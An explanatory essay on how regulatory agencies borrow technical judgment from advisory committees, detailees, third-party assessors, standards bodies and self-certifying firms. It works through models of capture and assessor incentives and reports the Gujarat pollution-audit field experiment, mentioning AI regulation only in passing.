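# How regulators without in-house expertise have borrowed it, and what that costs

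## Why agencies borrow technical judgment, and the five ways they do it

A legislature gives a regulatory agency legal power over some activity, such as selling medicines, flying aircraft or burning coal. To use that power, the agency has to answer technical questions, such as whether a drug trial was sound or whether a wing will hold. The people best able to answer them often work for the firms the agency regulates, or belong to a small circle of specialists elsewhere. Agencies therefore rely on borrowed expertise, meaning technical judgment from people outside their permanent staff. They get it from advisory committees, staff on loan (detailees), third-party assessors such as testing laboratories, the private bodies that write technical standards, and the regulated firms themselves, which in many industries certify their own products.

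It is slightly odd that agencies have to borrow expertise, because expertise is the usual reason for having them. The handbook chapter *Expertise and regulatory agencies* calls it their "raison d'etre".

### Why agencies run short

Pay is part of the explanation. In 2022, US federal employees with a professional degree or doctorate earned about 29 percent less in wages than private-sector workers with similar jobs and experience, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). With benefits included, the shortfall was still 22 percent, or about $25 an hour. Federal employees with no more than a high school education, by contrast, earned 17 percent more than their private-sector counterparts. Federal pay scales are compressed, so pay falls furthest short for the people a technical agency most needs. But the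 29 percent is an average over doctors, lawyers and scientists of every kind, and the Congressional Budget Office could not adjust for talent or motivation. It is a rough guide at best to the gap for machine-learning researchers, which is probably much wider.

Hiring is also slow. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024. The government has since told agencies to hire in under 80 days.

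Prestige can also draw experts away from agencies. Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, argues that job security and the discretion to use what they learn won't induce civil servants to become experts where a company or an elite university can offer more money or standing. Someone who cares about a disease, for example, may well prefer developing a drug for it to reviewing other people's applications at the Food and Drug Administration. This argument departs from a common account in political science, which holds that security and enough discretion are sufficient.

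The shortage of expertise is acute in artificial intelligence. The US government's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The pool of outside experts may be shrinking too. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and with them the knowledge needed to govern the technology.

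An agency could not keep some kinds of knowledge on its staff even with unlimited money, because they come from doing the job. Hilary Babcock, who sat on a federal committee on hospital infections, said in NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) that officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention know the research literature but do not work in hospitals, so they may not see what it takes to turn a finding into a ward routine.

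### Advisory committees

An advisory committee is a standing or temporary panel of outside experts that advises an agency, but the agency makes the decision. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of them. Congress passed it after a House inquiry found that committees were multiplying without common rules. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that the act applies when the President or an agency sets up or controls a group that includes at least one person from outside the federal workforce. The group cannot meet until it has filed a charter, which it must renew every two years. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". A federal officer calls and attends every meeting, the agency gives public notice (normally 15 days), and anyone may watch and read the papers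 unless an exemption in the open-meetings law applies.

The agency head normally picks the members, though Congress sometimes reserves seats. The commission on childhood vaccines, for example, must include a lawyer who represents injured people and another who represents manufacturers. Balance does not require every member to be disinterested. Some serve as "special government employees", who owe the government their own best judgment, file financial disclosures and are subject to conflict-of-interest laws. Others serve as "representatives" of an industry, a union or a campaign group. Agencies expect representatives to be partial and do not review them for conflicts, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner note.

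Committees are cheap. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports that members who receive a stipend typically get $200 a day, and others get only their travel costs. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023, 58 percent of them required by statute.

Explanations differ for why agency heads create the rest. Doherty argues that expert panels save staff from having to learn a new subject from scratch and review their drafts in public, which makes careless work embarrassing. The rival explanation is that department heads who distrust the career staff appoint panels to watch them. Using records of committees that agency heads created or renewed between 2001 and 2011, Doherty found strong support for the expertise explanation. That finding doesn't show whether the advice was any good. The political motive also persists. Brian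 Feinstein, a legal scholar, told Bloomberg Law that conservative presidents have often filled panels with like-minded experts as a counterweight to career officials.

Governments can also stop asking for advice. In 2025 the Trump administration ended about 160 advisory committees, some 15 percent of the total, and Bloomberg Law found that almost a third of those closures went against the responsible agency's recommendation. The White House told NPR that the committees were redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. Some of the advice continued in another form. The National Institutes of Health, for example, dissolved more than two dozen boards, many of which reviewed grant applications, and moved much of their work to ad hoc panels. The 1972 act does not cover those panels, so its guarantees of balance and openness no longer apply to that work.

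### Detailees

A detailee, or secondee, is a person whom another employer lends to an agency for a limited time. The main US authority for such loans is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the government's personnel office sets out the terms in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. State and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profit organisations may lend staff. A company that sells the technology in question may not, at least under this act. (Congress has given some departments, such as Defense, separate powers to exchange staff with private firms.)

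A loan requires a written agreement between the agency and the lender, and the consent of the person being lent. It lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the lender for at least twelve months before another assignment. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share.

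A detailee works much like a colleague. They see what the agency's staff see and may lead a project, but may not appraise or discipline staff. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies, including the ban on taking part in any matter in which their own organisation has a financial interest. Detailees also have a job to return to, which the agreement must protect, and that incentive is harder to address with a rule. OPM also tells agencies not to offer detailees permanent posts, so they normally take their knowledge with them when they leave.

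### Third-party assessors

A third-party assessor is an organisation, other than the agency or the regulated firm, that inspects, tests or audits the firm or its product. Since 2008, for instance, US law has required makers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts.

Before an assessor can do this kind of work, it usually needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent to do a given kind of assessment. An accreditation body examines the assessor's staff, equipment and procedures, commonly against an international standard such as ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, and re-examines them at intervals. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is able to measure lead in paint, but it is only indirect evidence that the laboratory reported a particular measurement truthfully.

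The European Union has built much of its product law on this model. Under a 2008 EU regulation, each member state names a single national accreditation body. For products that carry more than slight risk, such as most medical devices, the manufacturer must go to a notified body. This is a third-party assessor that a member state has designated to certify products under EU law, so called because the state must notify the European Commission of its choice. The manufacturer picks a notified body from any member state, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Depending on the law, the notified body examines the design file, the factory or the product, then issues or refuses a certificate. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union. National authorities police the market afterwards, but ordinarily no government official looks at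 the product before it goes on sale.

A notified body has more authority than an advisory committee because it makes the decision itself, and it is paid by the firm it judges. Lawmakers have begun to write similar outside audits into rules for AI developers.

### Standards bodies

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical standards that regulators adopt or accept. A standard might specify how strong a ladder rung must be, or how to measure its strength. Engineers from manufacturers, laboratories, customers and sometimes government sit on the committees, mostly at their employers' expense, and the body covers its other costs largely through membership fees and sales of the standards.

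US law makes these private standards the default. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's Circular A-119, a voluntary consensus body is open to interested parties, keeps a balance among them, follows due process, allows appeals, and decides by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. An agency can cite such a standard in a regulation, which makes a private committee's document binding on everyone the regulation covers.

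The EU gets a similar result in a different way. Its product laws set essential requirements in broad terms, and the Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a harmonised standard that gives the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, any product that meets the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must prove compliance on its own in some other way, and few firms would choose that if a usable standard exists.

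### Self-certification

In self-certification, a firm declares that its own product meets the rules, or its employees do so on the agency's behalf. For example, under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for American cars, and the manufacturer certifies on a label fixed to each vehicle that it meets them. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it buys and tests some vehicles, investigates complaints, and can order a recall or seek fines.

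ABC News contrasted NHTSA's crash tests with the self-policing of AI companies. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because car makers can sell a car without waiting for NHTSA to test it. The bigger difference is that car makers certify their cars against detailed public standards, and NHTSA can repeat the tests and compel a recall.

In the other form of self-certification, the agency authorises particular employees of the firm to make findings on the agency's behalf. US aviation law allows this, and Boeing staff approved parts of the 737 MAX under this arrangement. These employees answer to the agency for their findings, but the firm pays them and supervises the rest of their work.

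### The five ways compared

| Way of borrowing | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Usually the agency head | The agency | The members and, for the most part, the public | The agency | Federal Advisory Committee Act (1972) |
| Detailee | The agency and the lender, by agreement | Agency, lender or both | The detailee, alongside agency staff | The agency | Intergovernmental Personnel Act (1970); conflict-of-interest statutes |
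| Third-party assessor | Usually the regulated firm, from an approved list | Usually the regulated firm | The assessor; the agency if it asks | Often the assessor; the agency can step in later | Sector statutes; EU accreditation regulation (2008) and product laws |
| Standards body | The body and the employers that send people | Employers, member fees, sales of standards | Committee members | The committee on the text; the agency or the Commission on its legal force | US technology transfer act (1995) and Circular A-119; EU standardisation regulation (2012) |
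| Self-certification | The firm | The firm | The firm; the agency if it asks or tests | The firm; the agency can order a remedy | Sector statutes, such as the US vehicle safety act (1966) |

In practice, regulatory systems combine these methods. For a single medical device sold in Europe, industry engineers may have written the standard, a notified body issued the certificate, and the manufacturer's own laboratory supplied the test data.

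### What borrowing can cost

The best-known danger is capture, a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards a special interest, brought about by that interest. This definition follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which sets a high standard of proof. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in refutable terms and show that policy moved away from it. They must also show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, and did so effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

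Carpenter and Moss give an example of how easily people skip these steps. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

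Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would gain from scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and the agency. The requirement of intent matters a good deal for borrowed expertise, because engineers who have spent their careers in one industry may share its idea of what is reasonable without anybody having planned it. Their advice can still skew an agency's decisions, but under this definition that is bias rather than capture, and the remedy may be different.

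Errors are easier to count. A false pass is an assessment that reports compliance where there is none, and a false failure is the reverse. False passes tend to stay hidden because a firm will complain about a false failure but not about a false pass. The most direct way to find them is a back-check, an independent repeat of an assessor's measurement to see whether the assessor reported truthfully. For example, a second team might measure the same chimney a few days after the first.

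Borrowing also takes time and money. A committee has to meet and a notified body may have a queue, though either can be quicker than recruiting a specialist. When a firm pays an assessor's fees, the firm and its customers bear the cost instead of the agency.

The slowest harm to appear is the loss of the agency's own ability to judge. Staff who no longer test products forget how, or leave, and their replacements never learn. After some years, the agency may be unable to tell a good assessor from a bad one, or to check an assessor's work.

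These drawbacks mean little without a comparison. Carpenter and Moss compare weak capture with having no regulation. For an agency deciding whether to borrow judgment, it is more useful to compare borrowing with what its own staff could have done, who also make mistakes and keep firms waiting. In an invented example, 20 of 100 products break the rules. Assessors paid by the firms examine all 100 and miss half of the bad ones, so 10 pass. The agency's own inspectors catch nine in ten of the bad products they examine, but they have time for only 25 products. If they chose those at random, they would examine five bad products on average and catch four or five, so more than 15 would stay on sale.

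The assessors do badly compared with a perfect regulator, but they still remove more than twice as many bad products as the agency would. The agency can sometimes be the better choice, however. Inspectors who know where to look will find more bad products than a random draw would, and buyers may trust a product with a false certificate more than one that nobody has examined. The fees could also have paid for more inspectors if the legislature had been willing to collect them for that purpose and the agency had been able to hire.

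## What theory predicts about borrowed judgment

Economists have mostly studied borrowed judgment as a problem between someone who has to decide and someone who knows more. Four of their models are simple enough to work through by hand. They cover who really makes a decision, how much a biased adviser can convey, how a firm might buy an official's silence, and when an assessor will report bad news about a client.

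### Who really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal and an agent, here an agency and its expert, who must pick one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very harmful. The agency learns all the facts with probability E and the expert with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. Each chooses how hard to investigate, and investigating takes effort. The expert's favourite project is also the agency's favourite with probability α.

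If the agency knows the facts, it picks the project it prefers, whatever the expert recommends. If it doesn't, choosing blindly could mean picking the harmful project, so it accepts the expert's recommendation even though it knows their interests differ. The agency's expected benefit, before subtracting the effort of learning the facts, is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value of its preferred project.

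A hypothetical agency understands 10 percent of its files, and its expert understands 90 percent. The agency decides the 10 percent it understands. The expert in effect decides another 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), although the agency signs every approval. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. If their interests coincide 70 percent of the time, the agency gets its favourite project in about 67 percent of cases (10 + 0.7 × 81), compared with 10 percent without the expert. The agency is therefore far better off with the expert, even though it has lost most of its control.

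Overload and urgency shift more real authority to the expert, because they leave the agency less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

The loss of control has a benefit, because experts work harder when the agency is unlikely to overrule them. An agency that studies every file itself may therefore get less effort from its experts. But Aghion and Tirole point out that when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. Much borrowed judgment is either an open search or a check against a known rule. A committee asked which risks of a new drug deserve attention is doing an open search, and constant second-guessing might discourage its members. Testing whether paint exceeds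 a lead limit is a check against a known rule, so repeating some of a laboratory's measurements should make it more careful.

For advisory committees and standards bodies, the model implies that real authority depends on how much the agency's own staff know, regardless of who has the statutory power to decide. A notified body also has formal authority, so the model predicts that it will work harder than an adviser would and that the agency will have less control over the result. A detailee can make the agency more likely to know the facts, but only until the loan ends. Self-certification with a power of recall resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The firm goes ahead, and the agency steps in later if the harm is large enough to justify reversing course, so moderate mistakes will tend to stand.

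The model also predicts that an expert whose interests differ greatly from the agency's will withhold information that would help the agency investigate, because a better-informed agency might overrule the expert. An expert with the final say has no such reason to withhold information.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

An agency in Aghion and Tirole's model knows either everything or nothing. Advice usually leaves it somewhere in between, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how far. Their adviser knows the facts, sends a message that costs nothing and that nobody can verify, and then lives with whatever the decision-maker does. They proved that such an adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum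 to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof and corrected it. The theorem stands.)

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, set out the usual numerical example. The right decision, such as the proper level for a pollution limit, is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows θ. The agency wants the decision to equal θ, but the adviser wants it to equal θ + b, where b is a bias that both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wanted.

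Suppose b is 0.1. If the agency took exact reports at face value, an adviser who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The agency would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would start adding 0.2, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A cruder report can survive, however. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t. On hearing "low", the agency does best to choose the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + t)/2. The adviser will sort cases honestly only if they are indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly t. Their preferred decision at that point, t + b, must then lie halfway between the agency's two choices:

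t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½(1 − 4b).

With b at 0.1, the line falls at 0.3 and the agency chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between the two. An adviser who sees 0.28 wants 0.38, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "low".

With a bias of 0.1, there is no room for a third message. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Dean, 2017), shows that neighbouring ranges must differ in length by four times the bias, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven ranges fit. At 0.25 or above, the dividing line reaches zero and advice carries no information.

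Crude advice still helps the agency. With two messages, its average squared error is 37/1200, or about 0.031, which is about 63 percent lower than the 0.083 it would get by choosing 0.5 every time without advice. The adviser also loses from the crudeness and would gain from being able to commit to telling the truth. Because the agency already knows the bias exactly, disclosure of interests helps here only if it leads the agency to choose a less biased adviser.

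If the agency let the adviser decide, the adviser would choose θ + 0.1 every time and the squared error would be 0.01, a third of what it is under advice. Handing over the decision remains better than taking advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. An ignorant agency can therefore do better with a biased decision-maker than with an equally biased adviser, which is an argument for notified bodies over advisory committees. But the biases are unlikely to be equal, because an agency picks its committee members and a manufacturer picks its notified body. An assessor who passes everything is also much worse than one who always errs by the same small amount.

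Committee discussion and much of what engineers tell one another in standards meetings are close to this kind of cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, which people can withhold but cannot fake. Test results can be information of this second kind. A firm that certifies itself gives the agency little more than cheap talk unless the firm must hand over data that others can reproduce.

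The evidence a firm produces also depends on who will judge it. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models a firm that decides how much research to do before it seeks approval. If Congress reviewed new drugs itself, Tai suggests, a company might produce evidence just good enough to satisfy politicians, who hear from patients waiting for treatment. The Food and Drug Administration can insist on stronger evidence and so get better trials, but if it demands too much, the firm does better to give up the research. Tai's argument also suggests that firms that choose their own assessors have reason to choose whoever is easiest to satisfy, and then to do only as much testing as that assessor requires.

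### Buying silence with a job

In the models so far, the firm does not offer anyone a deal. Jean Tirole added that possibility in 1986, and he and Jean-Jacques Laffont developed it into a theory of regulatory capture in 1991. Their models involve a government, a supervisor and a firm. The supervisor may find evidence against the firm, and the firm will pay to keep it hidden. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) explain in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that the government can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for evidence that hurts the firm. The reward has to exceed what the firm would pay, so preventing the deal costs the government more when the firm has more at stake.

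In most of these models, the firm and the supervisor can enforce their bargain, even though no court would uphold it. De Chiara and Schwarz ask what happens if they can't. Their firm meets a new expert in every period, and each expert can hide bad evidence but can't invent any. The firm can only hint at a reward. An expert who has already filed a favorable report can't force the firm to deliver the reward, and the firm has no obvious reason to do so.

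Rewarding a lenient official with a well-paid job is worthwhile because the job is public, so later officials can see that leniency is rewarded. A secret bribe can't show them this. In the basic model, an implied promise of a bribe is therefore worthless, while an implied promise of a job can work without any conversation for an investigator to uncover.

De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with a product that is worth 20 to the firm and does 30 of damage if it is unsafe, which happens half the time. An expert who finds the danger can hide it in one case in five, at a personal cost of 0.5. If the firm values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, then by their formulas it can credibly promise a salary about 2.8 above what the expert could earn elsewhere. The government would have to pay about 2.3 for every adverse report to outbid that promise. If the firm values the next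 period at less than about 23 percent of the present one, perhaps because it seldom deals with the agency, it cannot credibly promise enough to sway the expert, and the problem disappears.

Banning officials from industry jobs would end these deals, but officials take useful knowledge with them when they leave, and some accept a government salary because they expect a better one later. De Chiara and Schwarz also cite earlier models in which the prospect of an industry job encourages officials to acquire expertise, or helps regulators and managers cooperate on investment. They prefer a conditional ban, under which only experts who reported evidence against the firm may join the industry. This removes the reward for silence while still letting some experts move into industry. It could backfire where the firm controls the level of danger, because a firm that wanted to hire an expert would have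 a reason to spend less on safety.

The risk that a promised job will sway judgment is most obvious with detailees and agency staff, and later evidence on officials' careers bears directly on it. Even a scientist on loan from a university may hope to work in industry afterwards. For a third-party assessor, the prospect of next year's contract has the same effect as a job offer, and rival assessors can see who gets the contract. Committee members may hope for consulting fees. Employees who certify their own firm's product can be swayed without any promise, because the firm already controls their pay and promotion.

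### When a paid assessor reports bad news

Suppose an assessor finds that a client's product breaks the rules. An honest report may lose the client. If r is the chance of that and V is what the client is worth, honesty costs r × V on average. A false pass costs the assessor nothing unless somebody finds out. If d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty, its expected cost is d × P. An assessor who cares only about money will therefore be honest only if

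d × P ≥ r × V.

Suppose the client is worth 100, the chance of losing it through honesty is 0.5, and the penalty is 200. Honesty then costs 50 on average, so d, the chance that a false pass is detected, must be at least 50/200, or 0.25. If the agency can find false passes only through back-checks, and these catch four out of five of the false passes they examine, it must repeat about 31 percent of assessments.

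That is a lot of checking, so an agency might prefer to change the other terms. A penalty of 1,000 would cut the required detection rate to 5 percent, but an assessor cannot pay more than it owns, and an agency with only three approved assessors may hesitate to close one. Cutting r is often more practical. If someone other than the client assigns the assessor, and the assessor loses future work after only one in twenty adverse reports, a detection rate of 2.5 percent is enough. A field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a package of similar changes.

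Competition among assessors can make lenient assessments more likely, because a disappointed client can easily go elsewhere. An assessor with many clients has more to lose from exposure than one that depends on a single large account. A company that certifies its own product stands to lose the profit from selling it, which is normally much larger than an audit fee, so the same fines and inspections deter it much less. Committee members whom the agency appoints and pays have no client to lose, unless they also work for the industry.

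Keeping d high requires somebody who can repeat the measurement and recognise a bad one. The agency therefore needs either some experts of its own or a second group of assessors whose income doesn't depend on the same firms. Checking a sample takes far fewer experts than assessing every product.

### Dependence is not proof of capture

An agency that relies on industry is not necessarily captured. In *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty starts from the debates over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. He argues that the more complex an activity is, the more its regulators need information that only the firms have. Policy may then favour the industry even if the regulators are doing their best for the public. Moss and Carpenter add in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a rule that favours industry may still serve the public better than a ban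 or no rule. They also note that complexity does not always leave regulators dependent on firms for information, and give American drug regulation as an exception because the regulation itself brings out so much information.

Industry knowledge can improve rules, and an agency that refuses to hear it to avoid industry influence makes worse decisions. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the agency would give up the 63 percent reduction in error.

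Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof for capture that rules out two common shortcuts. One is to infer capture from motive, which almost every regulated firm has. The other is to assume that whoever gained from a regulation arranged it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that this second inference is close to circular, because every regulation redistributes income and therefore has winners.

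A radio case shows how the second short cut can mislead. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to quiet pressure from established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Moss and Carpenter recount that listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, so the stations had little need to press for it.

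Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because intent is hard to document, but they think false accusations are now the more common error. Their standard is too strict for an agency deciding how to pay its assessors, though it suits a historian deciding whom to blame. If d × P is well below r × V, the agency has enough reason to change the arrangement, even if it cannot prove that any firm meant to corrupt anyone.

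### Predictions, and what the models leave out

Several of these predictions could be tested against data. If the theory is right, agencies will overrule their advisers most often where their own staff have studied the question, and least often when a deadline is close. They should also give less weight to advisers with larger conflicts of interest. If they follow conflicted advisers as readily as others, either the conflicts do little harm or the agencies are less shrewd than Sobel and Crawford assumed. Officials who later join a firm should have treated it more leniently beforehand, especially if the firm often appears before the agency. False passes should fall when clients can no longer choose or dismiss their assessors, or when back-checks become more likely.

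People care about more than money and policy. An engineer may refuse to sign a false report out of professional pride, even if nobody would find out. Blume and colleagues describe a version of the advice model in which the adviser wants to seem honest and, if that wish is strong enough, reveals everything. Reputation can also discourage honesty, since an assessor may become known among clients for being lenient.

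Some failures come from overlooking a risk rather than from calculation. Bamberger (2006) observes in *Regulation as Delegation* that the gatekeepers of companies' financial systems have gone along with managers' fraud even when the likely sanctions and damage to their reputations far exceeded anything they could gain. By the paid assessor's inequality, they should have been honest. Bamberger attributes such failures to the routines organisations use to save effort, which filter information and can screen out the signs of danger that a regulator wants them to notice. Larger penalties do little to address a risk that nobody in the organisation has noticed.

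Assessors also make mistakes, and a single false pass looks much the same whether the assessor was careless, unlucky or favouring the client. A large set of readings may distinguish these causes. Honest errors in measuring chimney smoke should fall on both sides of the legal limit, while favours to the client should leave unusually many readings just inside it. This works less well when assessors are searching for unknown defects, because honest oversights almost never produce false failures. A tired inspector who overlooks a crack produces a false pass, just as a corrupt one does.

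## Experiments on paid auditors and covert tests of certifiers

Researchers can count false passes only if they know the correct results. They can back-check an auditor's results, or submit a product that ought to fail and see whether it passes. Economists used back-checks in a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the auditors were hired and paid by the firms they audited. American government investigators and British journalists submitted products that ought to have failed.

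### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over factories that were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have outside audits in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, a non-profit that supports impact evaluations, helped fund the experiment.) The board had to monitor about 20,000 plants. An auditor visited each eligible plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

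The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the court had required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board didn't trust the reports, so it gave them only a cursory look, and industry went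 to court to end the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

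The reform therefore changed all the paid auditor's incentives described earlier. Auditors could no longer lose a client by reporting bad news, had a fair chance of being caught if they misreported, and had better-paid work to lose.

### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

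Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up numbers that looked safe, because the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit and the back-checks didn't. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or a captured regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the back-checks would have bunched there too. Auditors even reported some plants as dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring.

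Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 44 percent of readings over the limit, while auditors reported about 16 percent. The difference, 29 percent of all readings, is the trial's estimate of false passes. Auditors paid by the plants therefore missed or hid nearly two-thirds of the violations.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | about 5% |
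| Particle readings that auditors put just inside the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put just inside the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Plants knew the date of an audit in advance and may have run their filters harder that day, which could account for part of the gap between the audits and the unannounced back-checks. Advance notice doesn't explain the bunching, though, or why the gap shrank under the new rules, when plants still knew the date.

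The scheme had a larger gap that better auditors could not fix. In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. Some had a good reason, such as having changed their products, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding audits.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

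The new rules might have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. That would matter to an agency planning a similar reform, because a scheme that draws honest auditors to some plants leaves the dishonest ones to audit the rest, with no overall improvement.

Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second. They found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, slightly more than the 15-point difference between the two groups of plants as a whole. The levels these firms reported for a standard measure of organic waste in water were also higher under the new rules, by almost nine-tenths of the legal limit.

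The comparison also rules out some other explanations. If auditors had become more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, or because they had more money, they should have become more careful everywhere. Instead, they told the truth where the rules rewarded it and went on shading their reports elsewhere. (A stricter version of the test, which compares each firm's readings directly with back-checks, points the same way but uses far fewer readings, and its result could be due to chance.)

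The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, since auditors known for leniency would still win work. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

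There are hints that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, each made reporting more accurate. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump under the old rules. And once the researchers began back-checking plants under the old rules, auditors who had just been checked reported more accurately at other plants under those rules. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time.

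### Whether the plants got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

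This finding is less secure than the one about false passes. A handful of extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. However, they give good reasons to think those readings were real, including the plants' long records of violations. Nearly all the improvement was in water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

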